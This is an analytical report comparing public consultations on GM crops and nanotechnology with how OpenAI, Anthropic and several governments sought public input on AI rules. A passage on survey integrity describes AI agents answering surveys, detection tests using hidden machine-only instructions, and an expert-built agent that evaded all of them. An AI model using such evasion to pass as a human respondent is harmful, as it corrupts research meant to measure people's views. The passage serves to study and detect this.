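The first was almost entirely automatic. A model read participants' explanations in the cases where they disagreed with the ranker, then proposed new wording for the Spec. The ranker ranked the answers again with the new wording, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought the new rankings closer to the participants' rankings. In one version the model read large batches of conversations to find common patterns, and in another it studied one conversation at a time. The two versions produced many of the same proposals.

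In the second method, a researcher read the participants' preferences and wrote the proposals. A model then judged whether the participants' explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or had no bearing on it.

The researcher noticed things that the automatic method missed. In one conversation, the user hinted at suicidal thoughts, and the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice. But OpenAI expects that having a researcher read participants' explanations will become impractical as it consults more people.

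With either method, OpenAI had to generalise from a few conversations to a rule that would cover many others. It did not ask the participants whether they agreed with the rules it had derived from their answers.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It separated clarifications, where people wanted what the Spec already intended but stated poorly, from changes of principle. Reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, planned product changes, and practical limits such as whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends.

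OpenAI adopted some of the changes for the next release of the Model Spec, deferred others to later work, and rejected others on principle or because they were not feasible. It seems to have been most reluctant where it said participants had not been in a position to consider the risks. For example, a participant could rank a single political answer without thinking about what would happen if a campaign used the model to target millions of voters. Those who would allow erotica may not have weighed children's safety, or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

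The company also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The highest rules are hard limits that nobody outside OpenAI can override, such as the refusal to help make a bomb. Lower rules are defaults, which users or developers can change. For example, the model should generally make fun of a user who asks it to, despite its default against abusive language. The public was therefore most likely to influence rules that individual users could already change for themselves, though these defaults still matter because many people never change them.

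### An exercise with discussion

Meta gave participants more opportunity to think about consequences. In October 2023 it held a Community Forum on AI chatbots with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The forum was a deliberative poll, which surveyed participants before and after their discussions. About 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part online.

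Participants considered how chatbots should give advice and interact with people. At the end, majorities accepted chatbots that behave like humans and chatbots that use a person's past conversations to improve their answers, as long as people know about it. This conditional approval resembles the French panel's "yes, but" on GM crops. Participants in Anthropic's exercise could not work out such a compromise with each other, though any of them could have written one as a statement for others to vote on.

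### How OpenAI writes its rules in late 2026

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company drafts the Model Spec. Any employee can comment or propose a change, and dozens have contributed text. People from departments such as research, product, safety, policy and law approve the final version. OpenAI usually aims to describe how its models should behave up to three months ahead, so current models may not yet behave as the document describes.

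OpenAI says it has made many changes since 2024 because of public feedback, in which it includes feedback forms and published criticism as well as organised studies. A user's complaint about a confusing sentence can be useful even if it provides no evidence of what the public values. The company lists three other regular reasons for changes: problems that employees find in testing, new company policies, and new products.

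It also argues that more capable models will still need such a document, because intelligence does not determine how to trade one value against another.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a substantial rewrite of its Model Spec, reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The company added guidance on how a model should use context, such as earlier conversations, and new defaults on supporting human agency and following social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that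 the company also dropped most of its rules on style and began calling the model GPT instead of "the assistant".

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. The "red line" principles and the basic order in which the model obeys OpenAI, developers and users did not change. A rule on controlling the side effects of the model's actions moved to a lower level, where users can override it. OpenAI also removed sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious. It described the cuts as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

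It is unclear whether the changes that OpenAI adopted from the public in 2025 are still in the document. Based on Mowshowitz's comparison, the company probably didn't remove most of the old content, so a change to the rules on political subjects, for instance, had a good chance of surviving. A change to the model's tone would have been more at risk. Checking would require identifying which sentences came from the 2025 study and tracing them through the later versions. OpenAI has attributed the rewrite to what its models can now do, not to a new public study.

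### How Anthropic's constitution came about

Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a new constitution in January 2026. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the company wrote it with help from external experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. It does not appear to have asked a sample of the public, as it did in 2023, or to have started from the text those participants wrote.

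The new document relies more on explanation and judgement. If a user asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, Claude should assume the person wants to stay safe, and should answer. It should be more hesitant if someone asks for instructions for making such a gas at home. Anthropic supplements the constitution with guidance on sensitive subjects, including medical advice and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's preference for principles and rules of action, and thinks the October rewrite widened the difference.

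Anthropic still uses the constitution. It trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, to behave in line with the values the document describes. But the constitution applies only to the company's main production models, so it may not cover models that Anthropic builds for research or keeps for internal use.

Anthropic has said that Claude's constitution reflects its current thinking and will change (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, agrees that it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, since public debate about it has barely begun. Beltoft and colleagues, who want countries to develop constitutions for their own AI models with their citizens, judged Claude's by five standards, including whether each statement has a traceable justification, whether the document makes clear who wrote it and for whom, and whether the people it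 affects helped write it. They concluded that it did not sufficiently cover some critical points.

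## Do the failings of the GM debates recur in public input on AI?

Some of the failings do recur. Anthropic and OpenAI avoided the worst recruitment problem of GM Nation?, and both changed some of their rules after asking the public. But they gave participants less say over what was discussed than most of the GM debates did, and the organisers controlled nearly every step between a participant's answer and a finished rule. Some governments that invited open comments on AI have repeated the older mistakes more fully.

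| Failing in the GM debates | Does it recur? |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative recruitment | Less in the companies' panels, which miss other people instead; fully in open government consultations |
| Narrow framing | Yes, and OpenAI's exercise was narrower than GM Nation? |
| Capture by outsiders | No sign of it so far, though AI-written answers have made it easier |
| Control by the sponsor | Yes, at almost every stage |
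| Little influence on decisions | Partly: a few rules changed, but the companies alone decided which |

### Who was missing from the panels?

Most people who returned the GM Nation? forms already had firm opinions about GM crops. Anthropic and OpenAI recruited participants instead of waiting for them to come forward. Recruiters usually pay participants, which gives people with no strong feelings about AI a reason to answer, so campaigners are much less likely to be over-represented.

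A fee does not bring in people whom the organisers exclude. Anthropic required its recruits to be familiar with generative AI. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023. But on that figure, the requirement could have excluded around four adults in ten. Some of them will still encounter AI, for instance when an employer uses it to sort their job applications.

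The organisers had a practical reason, since people who knew nothing about AI had submitted unusable statements in trials. Participants in the PABE study of the 1990s also knew little about GM crops, yet they asked good questions. However, the PABE participants had two hours with a facilitator rather than the web page that Anthropic gave its participants. Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching and more time for discussion in communities with little experience of AI.

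OpenAI lists its English-reading requirement among the causes of selection bias in its 2025 study. In Mexico or Japan, the requirement probably favoured better-educated people. It also excluded people who use ChatGPT only in Spanish or Japanese, although the Model Spec applies to their conversations too. Outside the United States, the study averaged fewer than 40 people per country. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the study can't show what people in Kenya, for example, want from a model.

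These gaps are real, but government consultations open to anyone have done worse. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three national consultations on AI. The American one was about whether developers should release a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can run the model.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Openly available model weights | A national plan for ethical and sustainable AI |
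| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Written responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36 per cent of published responses | Individuals, 74 per cent | Academics, 58 per cent |

GM Nation? received about 40 times as many forms as these three consultations together. None of the governments advertised widely. Colombia's ministry released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the invitation. One respondent complained that it was hard to find. American officials announced their consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in a formal notice with nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Most respondents answered only a few of them.

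Australia made the most effort, with an online town hall for 345 people and a series of smaller meetings. Its consultation also overlapped with an official report on Robodebt, a government scheme that had unlawfully used automated calculations to demand money back from welfare claimants, and may have benefited from the bad publicity.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that the American respondents were insiders with a stake in the dispute over open models. That is plausible but cannot be confirmed, because 81 of the 241 individuals were anonymous. Those 81 strongly favoured open models. Officials could learn from their arguments, but could not use their number to gauge public opinion, for the same reason that GM Nation?'s forms could not measure British opinion.

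### Could participants ask who profits?

People in the PABE groups wanted to know why anyone needed GM crops, who had decided to develop them, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. Similar questions about AI might be whether a company should sell a chatbot as a companion for lonely people, how the company makes money from them, and who pays if the chatbot's advice injures someone.

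OpenAI's exercise had almost no place for such questions. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose its prompts by starting from 12 parts of the Model Spec that involved debatable values, such as fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation. Participants were therefore commenting on subjects that OpenAI had already decided to have rules about. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that the Model Spec had also come to include a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or to keep people on the site without benefit to them. None of the 12 parts dealt with that subject, although people might well have had opinions about it.

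For each prompt, participants also rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (something to avoid) to +10 (something to do). They could add their own criteria, but nobody else saw these additions. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made criteria may have anchored people's answers or left out concerns that mattered to them.

The scoring made this worse. When OpenAI later used the criteria to score its models, it multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. A ready-made criterion rated by 16 people therefore counted twice as much (the fourth root of 16 is 2) as a participant's own criterion with the same average but only one rating. Trusting 16 ratings more than one makes statistical sense, but the participant's own criterion had only one because OpenAI had not shown it to anybody else.

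A participant could still have written that the company should not be in this business, but OpenAI used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, contradictory or largely irrelevant to the prompt. This filter would probably have removed an objection to the whole product as irrelevant.

Anthropic's exercise was more open, because participants voted on one another's statements. Even so, the organisers asked only for rules about a chatbot's behaviour, and moderators removed statements that could not become such rules. In trials without example statements, participants often proposed statements outside the subject. Huang and colleagues attributed this to confusion, which surely explains some of it. But the PABE groups also went beyond the crops to ask about the companies and regulators behind them, and those questions were among their most useful.

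Independent research suggests that people want to talk about AI in a similar way. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) reviews 30 studies, mostly from Britain, for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute that favours public involvement. Across surveys and panels, people wanted independent regulation with "teeth" and a way to appeal against automated decisions. They worried about jobs, privacy and inequality, and trusted private companies less than other organisations to develop and regulate AI.

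People's opinions also depended on who would use a system and for what. One member of a citizens' panel on biometrics thought that using the technology to withdraw your own money was uncontroversial, unlike police using it to identify people in the street. More information did not reliably make people more favourable. In a 2023 British survey, graduates and people who felt better informed were less likely to see benefits in facial recognition or targeted advertising.

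Many of these studies were about systems other than chatbots, and the review was quick rather than exhaustive. But an exercise that the Collective Intelligence Project ran for OpenAI in 2023 supports the same conclusion. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), about 1,000 people ranked the risks of AI, and their answers showed that they worried about misuse and overreliance and wanted regulation. So when OpenAI designed the 2025 study, it already had evidence that people wanted to discuss more than the wording of answers.

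The companies can reply that a behaviour specification is about behaviour, and that an exercise with a definite task produces more useful results. There is some evidence for the second point. An employee of one AI lab told researchers about an event where members of the public discussed the benefits and harms of AI in general. It lacked focus, and the company did not think it had a useful effect.

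A regulator of GM crops could say that the law let it consider only safety. An AI company has a weaker excuse, because it decides what to build, whom to sell it to and how to make money from it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes aligning a system with people's preferences from giving them collective control, which also depends on what design decisions are open to them. OpenAI's participants helped with alignment but had no part in collective control. GM Nation? was more open, since people could at least say at its meetings that they did not want the technology.

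### Are the respondents still people?

The industry complained that campaigners had prompted people to send in GM Nation? forms. The published accounts of the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises mention no organised campaign, and a campaign group would find it hard to get its members into a recruited panel. But while the organisers of GM Nation? could assume that a person had filled in each form, survey respondents can now have a language model write their answers, or give the whole survey to an AI agent, a program that operates a web browser by itself.

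Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested how often people use AI to answer online surveys. In July and August 2025 they gave 250 Americans a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded what the respondents typed and pasted. They suspected AI help in fewer than 10 per cent of responses from some groups on Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, but in over 80 per cent of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They simply asked one group of 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, and suspected none of them of using it. But they could not confirm any of their suspicions, and a person who pastes an answer may only have had a model correct the grammar.

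Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, did more to check their method. They tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several AI agents. Five tests worked well, some based on typing patterns and others on instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Only 2.4 per cent of the in-person respondents failed any of the five, but on seven online platforms the share ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

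These tests are designed to detect agents and may miss a person who copies a paragraph from a chatbot, which helps to explain why Xu and Malkin's figure for Mechanical Turk was so much higher. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 per cent of participants in a small Prolific trial copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That figure is an upper limit on AI use, since people also copy text for other reasons.

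Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that the danger to surveys is overstated and that the warnings confuse separate risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but Zhang and colleagues' low figure for Prolific gives their argument some support.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of platform matters. If a share f of respondents are machines that all choose the same answer, and a share p of the real people choose it, the survey will report

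(1 − f)p + f

Suppose that people are evenly divided. If 6 per cent of respondents are machines, the survey will show 53 per cent support, a tolerable error. If 41 per cent are machines, it will show about 70 per cent. That is the worst case, because it assumes that every respondent who failed the tests is a machine and that all the machines give the same answer. But Zhang and colleagues did find an effect of this kind when they asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests rated it more than twice as highly as those who passed.

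Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. None of the tests it faced caught it, but it cost $6.23 per survey and participants earned only $1, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents would lose money. That would deter people who answer surveys for a living, but not an organisation with an interest in the result, which could submit 300 false responses for less than $2,000. Identity checks at enrolment would probably prevent this on the better platforms, but an open government consultation that accepts anonymous comments has no such protection.

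Machine-written answers are a particular problem for a company that wants to know what people value. OpenAI used participants' written explanations to work out which rules they wanted. If a chatbot wrote some of these explanations, OpenAI would have mistaken a model's habits for the public's opinions. Neither of the company's posts on the study describes a check for AI-written answers, so readers can't tell whether the rate was low, as it was on Prolific.

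### How much did the sponsors control?

OpenAI controlled every stage of its study, from choosing the prompts to deciding which changes to accept. It used its own models for much of the work in between.

The ministry that paid for the German assessment of GM crops had less control than OpenAI did, because a research institute ran the assessment. OpenAI's control of every stage doesn't prove that it distorted the results. The company published the data, so anyone who suspects a biased reading of the explanations can read them too. It also reported where people disagreed with its rules and listed many of the weaknesses itself. It warned that a process with so many automated parts might not be legitimate enough, because people find such parts hard to interpret.

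But publishing the answers doesn't help with questions that OpenAI never asked. OpenAI also produced a shorter set of at most four criteria per prompt by choosing highly rated ones that were compatible with each other. Hitzig and colleagues say this set often reflects the dominant views among participants. Britain's 1994 consensus conference lost its minority opinions in much the same way. OpenAI did better in one respect, because it also released a full set that kept the conflicting criteria.

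Anthropic shared control with the Collective Intelligence Project, which moderated the statements. Five of the seven people who wrote the research paper came from Anthropic and two from the Collective Intelligence Project. Sharing control is better than having the company do everything, but both partners wanted the method to succeed.

The clearest evidence of pressure from a sponsor comes from *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), which is based on interviews with people in AI labs about public participation. One interviewee, from a large unnamed company, remembered managers telling a team to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person described colleagues who treated a conversation with a few Black people as proof that a product was fair. This is one employee's account, and it isn't evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI in particular, but it shows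 that a company can interfere without leaving any trace in the published results.

### What happened to the answers

Groves and colleagues, who also work for the Ada Lovelace Institute, spoke to 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked in AI companies and three were outside experts. The interviewees liked the idea of involving the public but had seen little of it. Public participation was expensive, and it was usually unclear who in a company was responsible for it. Employees were not rewarded for taking it up, and some worried about exploiting the people they consulted. Companies had little reason to publish what they learned, and one interviewee thought that five years of bad headlines about the industry had not affected share prices or revenue.

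When companies did consult outsiders, they mostly asked experts. Groves and colleagues concluded that participants got no decision-making power and that the exercises had little lasting effect. The finding that public participation was rare is more convincing because the interviewees were mostly people with an interest in it, who had probably seen more of it than their colleagues had.

Some of this has changed since the interviews, which took place before Anthropic's exercise and OpenAI's studies. Those were much larger and led to published data. The interviewees found it hard to consult people about a general-purpose model because nobody could say what it would be used for. OpenAI sensibly addressed this by asking about particular conversations. Both companies have also changed rules for released models.

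Other obstacles remain. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI, found progress, but also limited training and uneven support from employers. *Participatory AI* (2025) reports that most public participation still comes after developers have made the main design decisions, and usually informs or consults people rather than sharing control with them.

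*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that the large companies have explored democratic control of their models but do not seem to have adopted it in any meaningful way. The companies do still hold the authority, but this conclusion understates the results of public input. A company that changes even one rule because of public input has done more than the British government is known to have done after the GM Nation? debate.

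OpenAI's process was weakest near the end. OpenAI turned participants' answers into proposed rules but did not ask them whether the proposals matched what they meant, which it names as a limitation. Going back to them would not have been difficult, since 685 of them returned for a follow-up study. They and 297 new participants ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts, and OpenAI tested whether the criteria from the first study could predict these rankings. Participants preferred the answer that the criteria scored higher a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The criteria were better at predicting the averaged ranking of the whole group, putting about 75 per cent of pairs in the right order.

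So the criteria gave some information about what people wanted, but were a poor guide to what any one person would choose. That is a good reason to check a rule with people before saying it reflects their wishes. Hundreds of participants had returned by then, so OpenAI could have shown them the proposed rules.

The three governments were not much more responsive. Aaronson and Moreno used a standard scale of participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide. They found that all three had informed the public, asked for its views and acknowledged them, but none had really changed policy in response. The American report did not show how the comments had affected it. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure as the draft. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and used them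 to refine the plan, but the plan did not show where.

That verdict seems a little harsh on Australia. Its government published a response that linked people's concerns to planned measures, and it set up a temporary group of experts after respondents asked for specialist oversight. The result is modest, and officials may have wanted such a group anyway, but outsiders could at least see what the government had done with the comments.

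### Why the companies keep the final say

When OpenAI announced its 2025 results, it wrote that no single person or organisation should decide how AI behaves for everyone. But it kept that decision for itself, partly because participants could not see some of the risks and did not have to weigh one principle against another.

The published criteria support part of this argument. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Two of the four criteria in the short version are that the model should avoid expressing personal opinions and that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would hold both views, but it would be hard for a model to act on both at once. Someone has to decide which criterion matters more, because adding up ratings will not settle that question.

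Anthropic left conflicts between the public's principles to the model. Huang and colleagues included each principle separately without saying which should prevail, and they accept that this would need much more human judgement in practice.

This is a good case for having someone review the public's answers before they become rules, but a weaker one for leaving the review entirely to the company's employees. A company can judge better than outsiders whether a rule is technically feasible, but it has a commercial interest in some of the outcomes, such as how much erotica a model will write. Some of the ignorance that OpenAI cites also resulted from how it designed the exercise. It did not tell participants about large-scale manipulation or ask them to consider children's safety, then gave those gaps as reasons for caution about their answers.

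British ministers were in a similar position in 2004, when they discounted hostile answers to a questionnaire because the respondents had selected themselves. The objection was fair in both cases, but the organisation that made it had also paid for the exercise and could have asked for a better one.

### Did anyone independent check?

Six social scientists observed GM Nation? from the inside, and much of what people know about its faults comes from them. Neither Huang and colleagues nor OpenAI mentions an independent evaluator. Both tested their results themselves and were fairly frank about the weaknesses.

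Outside researchers can reanalyse the published votes and rankings to check, for example, whether a different cut-off would have produced a different constitution, or whether people in India disagreed with people in the United States. Aaronson and Moreno did something similar after the three governments' consultations ended, using public documents and the comments.

The evaluators of GM Nation? could do more than that because they could attend the meetings and had copies of the minutes. They learned that the Steering Board had not settled its objectives when the work began, which they could not have learned from the questionnaires. The equivalent at OpenAI would be sitting in on the internal review that decided which of the public's proposals to adopt.

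## Which lessons carry over to AI, and what design follows from them?

Most of what the GM debates taught about recruitment and framing applies to AI, and the lesson about sponsors applies even more strongly. The lesson about timing is different for AI, because people already use AI products and a company can revise its rules. British institutions tried to apply the lessons of GM to nanotechnology from 2004, with one clear success and several exercises that seem to have changed very little.

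### Where the comparison breaks down

The GM debates concerned a few licensing decisions, whereas a behaviour specification contains many defaults, any of which the company can change in the next version. The lesson that the public must be consulted before the decision therefore applies less strongly to AI, because a company can withdraw a bad default, while GM pollen can't be recovered once it has spread. But the lesson that specific answers have more influence than general ones applies more strongly. A minister could respond to public unease by waiting, but unease gives little guidance to someone drafting a rule on medical questions. Because defaults are easy to change, one that reflects the public's contribution can also be removed without anyone noticing, so somebody has to check more than once that the contribution is still there.

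Governments made the decisions about GM crops, whereas companies write the behaviour specifications for AI. MPs could ask Margaret Beckett why she had ignored the public, but they cannot routinely question company executives in the same way. This makes it harder to apply the lesson that the public has more influence when decision-makers must respond in public. The lessons about the sponsor's control and about settling its obligations beforehand therefore become more important.

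A Danish panel advised the Danish parliament, but a chatbot's defaults usually apply in both Denmark and India. A single national panel is therefore a poor model for AI, and representative recruitment matters even more. To estimate opinion in each country to within five percentage points, a company would need a random sample of about 385 people per country. That is more than 7,300 people across the 19 countries in OpenAI's 2025 study, which had about 1,000 participants. A company could let its defaults differ between countries, but a government that dislikes criticism might then demand a default that suits it.

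Finally, GM Nation? was about crops that British farmers had never grown commercially, while chatbots are already in wide use. Participants can draw on experience and try two versions of a chatbot side by side, so early discussion matters less for a single default. It matters more for the product as a whole, which the company has already decided to sell. Wide use also makes the public's influence easier to measure, because a company can run the old and new defaults on the same conversations and compare the answers, which nobody could do with British farm policy.

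### What nanotechnology took from GM

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices on a scale of billionths of a metre. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a public debate about it before opinions became entrenched.

For *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues interviewed ten people who had been involved in GM policy, including regulators, scientists and campaigners, to find lessons for nanotechnology. They thought comparing the two technologies directly was probably of limited value, and studied how institutions had handled a new technology in its early years.

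One lesson is that judging each product separately can miss the products' combined effect. John Beringer, who had chaired the committee that assessed releases of GM organisms in Britain, explained that it could approve an insect-resistant oilseed rape because the crop would cover little land and so have little effect on birds. He said the effect would be enormous if every farmer grew such crops, but there was no mechanism for adding the effects together. Defaults for a chatbot raise the same problem. A slightly slanted description of a tax does little harm in one conversation, but it could matter if millions of people read it.

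Kearnes and colleagues also found that scientists had held ambitious visions of the future that the public never got to discuss. A former chief bioscientist at the company Zeneca remembered a lecture in the early 1970s in which, he thought, the speaker had predicted the end of the chemical industry by the millennium. Official discussion later covered only risk. Regulators had borrowed their methods from nuclear power and agricultural chemicals, which Kearnes and colleagues describe as a tendency to "fight the last war". Anyone who applies the remedies for GM to AI could make the same mistake.

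The paper argues that campaigners followed public unease more than they created it. Greenpeace was unsure what to do after its first protest against GM soya in 1996, and Friends of the Earth took up the issue only in 1998. This evidence comes partly from campaigners themselves and from the researchers' own experience. Two of the five researchers, Brian Wynne and Robin Grove-White, had been making similar arguments about GM for years, so the paper mostly extends their case rather than testing it.

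### Did the nanotechnology debates go better?

*Democratic technologies* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007) reviewed six British projects that brought scientists and the public together. Ten of the 11 members of the public interviewed, and seven of the eight scientists, thought taking part had been worthwhile. The interviewees had volunteered, so they may have been unusually keen. One scientist later proposed research into how cells react to nanoparticles, because nobody could tell a woman whether she should use a sunscreen containing them on her children.

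The projects had much less effect on policy. Gavelin and colleagues found little evidence that decision-makers used the findings. A government group had promised a formal reply to NanoJury UK, a citizens' jury held in Halifax in 2005, but had not delivered it when their review came out. Starting early had also made the discussions harder. One evaluator said it was difficult to grasp what there was to discuss, and that some sessions had been flat.

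The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds research, did better in 2008. It had £15 million for nanotechnology in medicine and needed to narrow the subject. A group of 22 people in each of four cities (London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea) met twice to consider six possible areas. Participants liked early diagnosis and better-targeted drugs most. They were most doubtful about "theranostics", devices that diagnose a condition and release the treatment automatically, because patients would lose control.

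Corbyn's *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public* (2008) reported that the council chose the two areas the public had rated highest and left out theranostics. *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008), on Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, attributes the dialogue's success to its link with a real decision. Jones, a physicist, advised the council and sat on the dialogue's steering committee, so he was not a neutral judge. The council also consulted scientists, companies and doctors, who might have led it to the same choice. But Jones told Corbyn that scientists had been excited about theranostics, which makes it more likely that the public changed the result. *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, also on Soft Machines, reports that council staff attended the workshops and that many participants took this as a sign that the council was serious.

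France's national debate on nanotechnology went much worse. Seven ministries commissioned it for the winter of 2009–10 and expected 10,000 to 15,000 people at the meetings, but only 3,216 came, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Espoirs et malheurs de la démocratie sanitaire*. Protesters disrupted several meetings. After vandals damaged the room for a session at Orsay, the organisers closed the session to the public and showed it online. Chemistry World's *Protestors have caused the public to be banned from nanotechnology debates* reports that nine other meetings had gone ahead successfully.

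CosmeticsDesign's *France's public nano-debate suffers from continued protests* (2010) relays press reports that a Grenoble group, Pièces et Main d'Œuvre, was behind a number of the disturbances. The group said the debate was public only in name because the important decisions had already been made. It had some grounds, since public bodies had put 193 million euros into a nanotechnology centre in Grenoble without debating it first. The group also objected to discussing uses one by one, because it considered the whole problem political. That objection applies to the British workshops too, where the council would fund nanotechnology under all six options.

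A later European exercise used a game to discuss nanotechnology, but d'Angelo and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had taken up its recommendations. In that field, then, starting early helped less than having a decision-maker who needed an answer.

### Five design choices and their costs

An AI company could begin as the EPSRC did, with a decision that it must make and has not yet made. It should combine a representative survey with a deliberating panel, which is the expensive part. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and Collective Decisions* that face-to-face assemblies often have room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A large company can afford that for a few important defaults a year but not for all of them. Jones likewise did not expect the EPSRC to consult the public on every funding decision, because the process had been slow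 and expensive.

The survey and the panel may also disagree, so the company should decide beforehand how to respond if they do. A sensible rule is to put the panel's wording to a new sample of the public and publish both results.

Participants should be able to alter the question, because a sponsor may not know what it has left out. But the discussion may then lose focus. Many of the recommendations on nanotechnology covered several policy areas at once, and no single government department could easily act on them. To reduce this risk, an organiser can start with a concrete question and let the panel amend it after the first day. The sponsor would then answer the original question and the additions separately, even if it could only say who else had the power to act. This takes longer, and a survey on the original question may no longer match what the panel discussed, so at least one survey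 has to follow the discussion.

Before recruiting the panel, the company should name someone with the authority to change the specification and set a date for that person to reply to the panel. The company would be promising only an answer, so executives would not have to commit to adopting rules they haven't seen. The main weakness is that such a promise is hard to enforce. The company could write the deadline into its contract with the organisation running the panel, and let that organisation publish its own account if the company misses it.

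The reply should give reasons for each refusal. One participant in the nanotechnology dialogues said the dialogue would succeed even if officials disagreed with the group, as long as they had considered its views. OpenAI has partly done this by reporting which changes it adopted in 2025 and why it held back on others.

Fulay and colleagues provide some indirect experimental support. They showed 181 people online workplace policy decisions that went against what each person wanted. People who could explore other participants' views and hear about their experiences considered the decisions more legitimate than people who could not. But the experiment tested hearing from fellow citizens, and hearing a company's reasons may not have the same effect. A company could also share participants' views and experiences to win acceptance for a decision it was never willing to reconsider, so the fact that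 people see a decision as more legitimate doesn't show that the public influenced it.

Publishing some reasons would reveal an unannounced product or a way around a safety rule. The company could explain those reasons to independent evaluators in confidence and tell the public that it had done so.

The evaluators should start before anyone else. Rowe and colleagues recall that the contractors for GM Nation? were uneasy when they suddenly learned that somebody would evaluate their work. Rowe and colleagues compare judging an exercise without agreed criteria to a football match in which the goal posts appear only at the final whistle. Criteria fixed in advance can miss important, unexpected findings, so they used set criteria but stayed open to other findings. Evaluators paid by a company have a reason to be kind to it, so their contract should let them attend internal meetings and publish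 without the company's approval.

### A constitution that records disagreement

At the end of such a process somebody has to write a text, and people will still disagree about what it should say. Beltoft and colleagues, who work at the University of Southern Denmark, proposed a "living constitution" that keeps a record of disagreement. They had in mind national AI models with a public mandate, but a company could use the same method. Each provision would carry one of three labels:

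| Label | When it applies | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Discussion has ended without serious objection | The model must not invent quotations from politicians |
| Contested | Groups still disagree about values after informed discussion | Whether the model should give an opinion on abortion when a user asks |
| Underdetermined | The text deliberately leaves the matter open until the circumstances are known | Which country's election law applies to a conversation |

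A contested provision has a main version and one or more minority versions, and all have equal standing in the document. Each comes with a record of who proposed it and why. The same body drafts all of them, because a minority's position could otherwise lose because it was badly drafted. If one group ends up in the minority in every edition, readers can see that and ask whether somebody has captured the process. Britain's 1994 consensus conference left no such record.

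Beltoft and colleagues do not prescribe what a model should do with a contested provision. The model could describe the range of positions, refer the matter to a person, or follow the main version by default while some services choose another. This flexibility is practical, but it returns a good deal of power to the developer, who would choose among these options.

To qualify as contested, a disagreement must survive informed discussion, belong to a group and not just individuals, and concern values instead of facts that evidence could settle. Whoever proposes the label must show that the disagreement meets these tests. The tests are meant to stop people from using the label to avoid hard decisions, but critics of GM crops might well have failed them. A committee that believed in the deficit model, or saw the dispute as one about facts, could have marked the approval of GM crops as settled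 in good faith. Evaluators should therefore look closely at cases where a committee refuses the label.

### What the simulation assumed

Beltoft and colleagues tested the procedure in a simulation where 1,000 citizens propose provisions and a committee of 50 votes on them. Developers hold 25 of the seats, and citizens drawn at random fill the rest. Every provision is either harmful or harmless. Honest members judge this correctly 85 per cent of the time, while members acting in bad faith vote for a harmful provision 95 per cent of the time. A run succeeds if at least 90 per cent of the adopted provisions are harmless.

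The text stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three quarters of the committee acted in good faith. At least 95 per cent of runs succeeded with up to 55 per cent of citizens proposing harmful provisions in bad faith, or with up to 80 per cent flooding the committee with false claims of disagreement.

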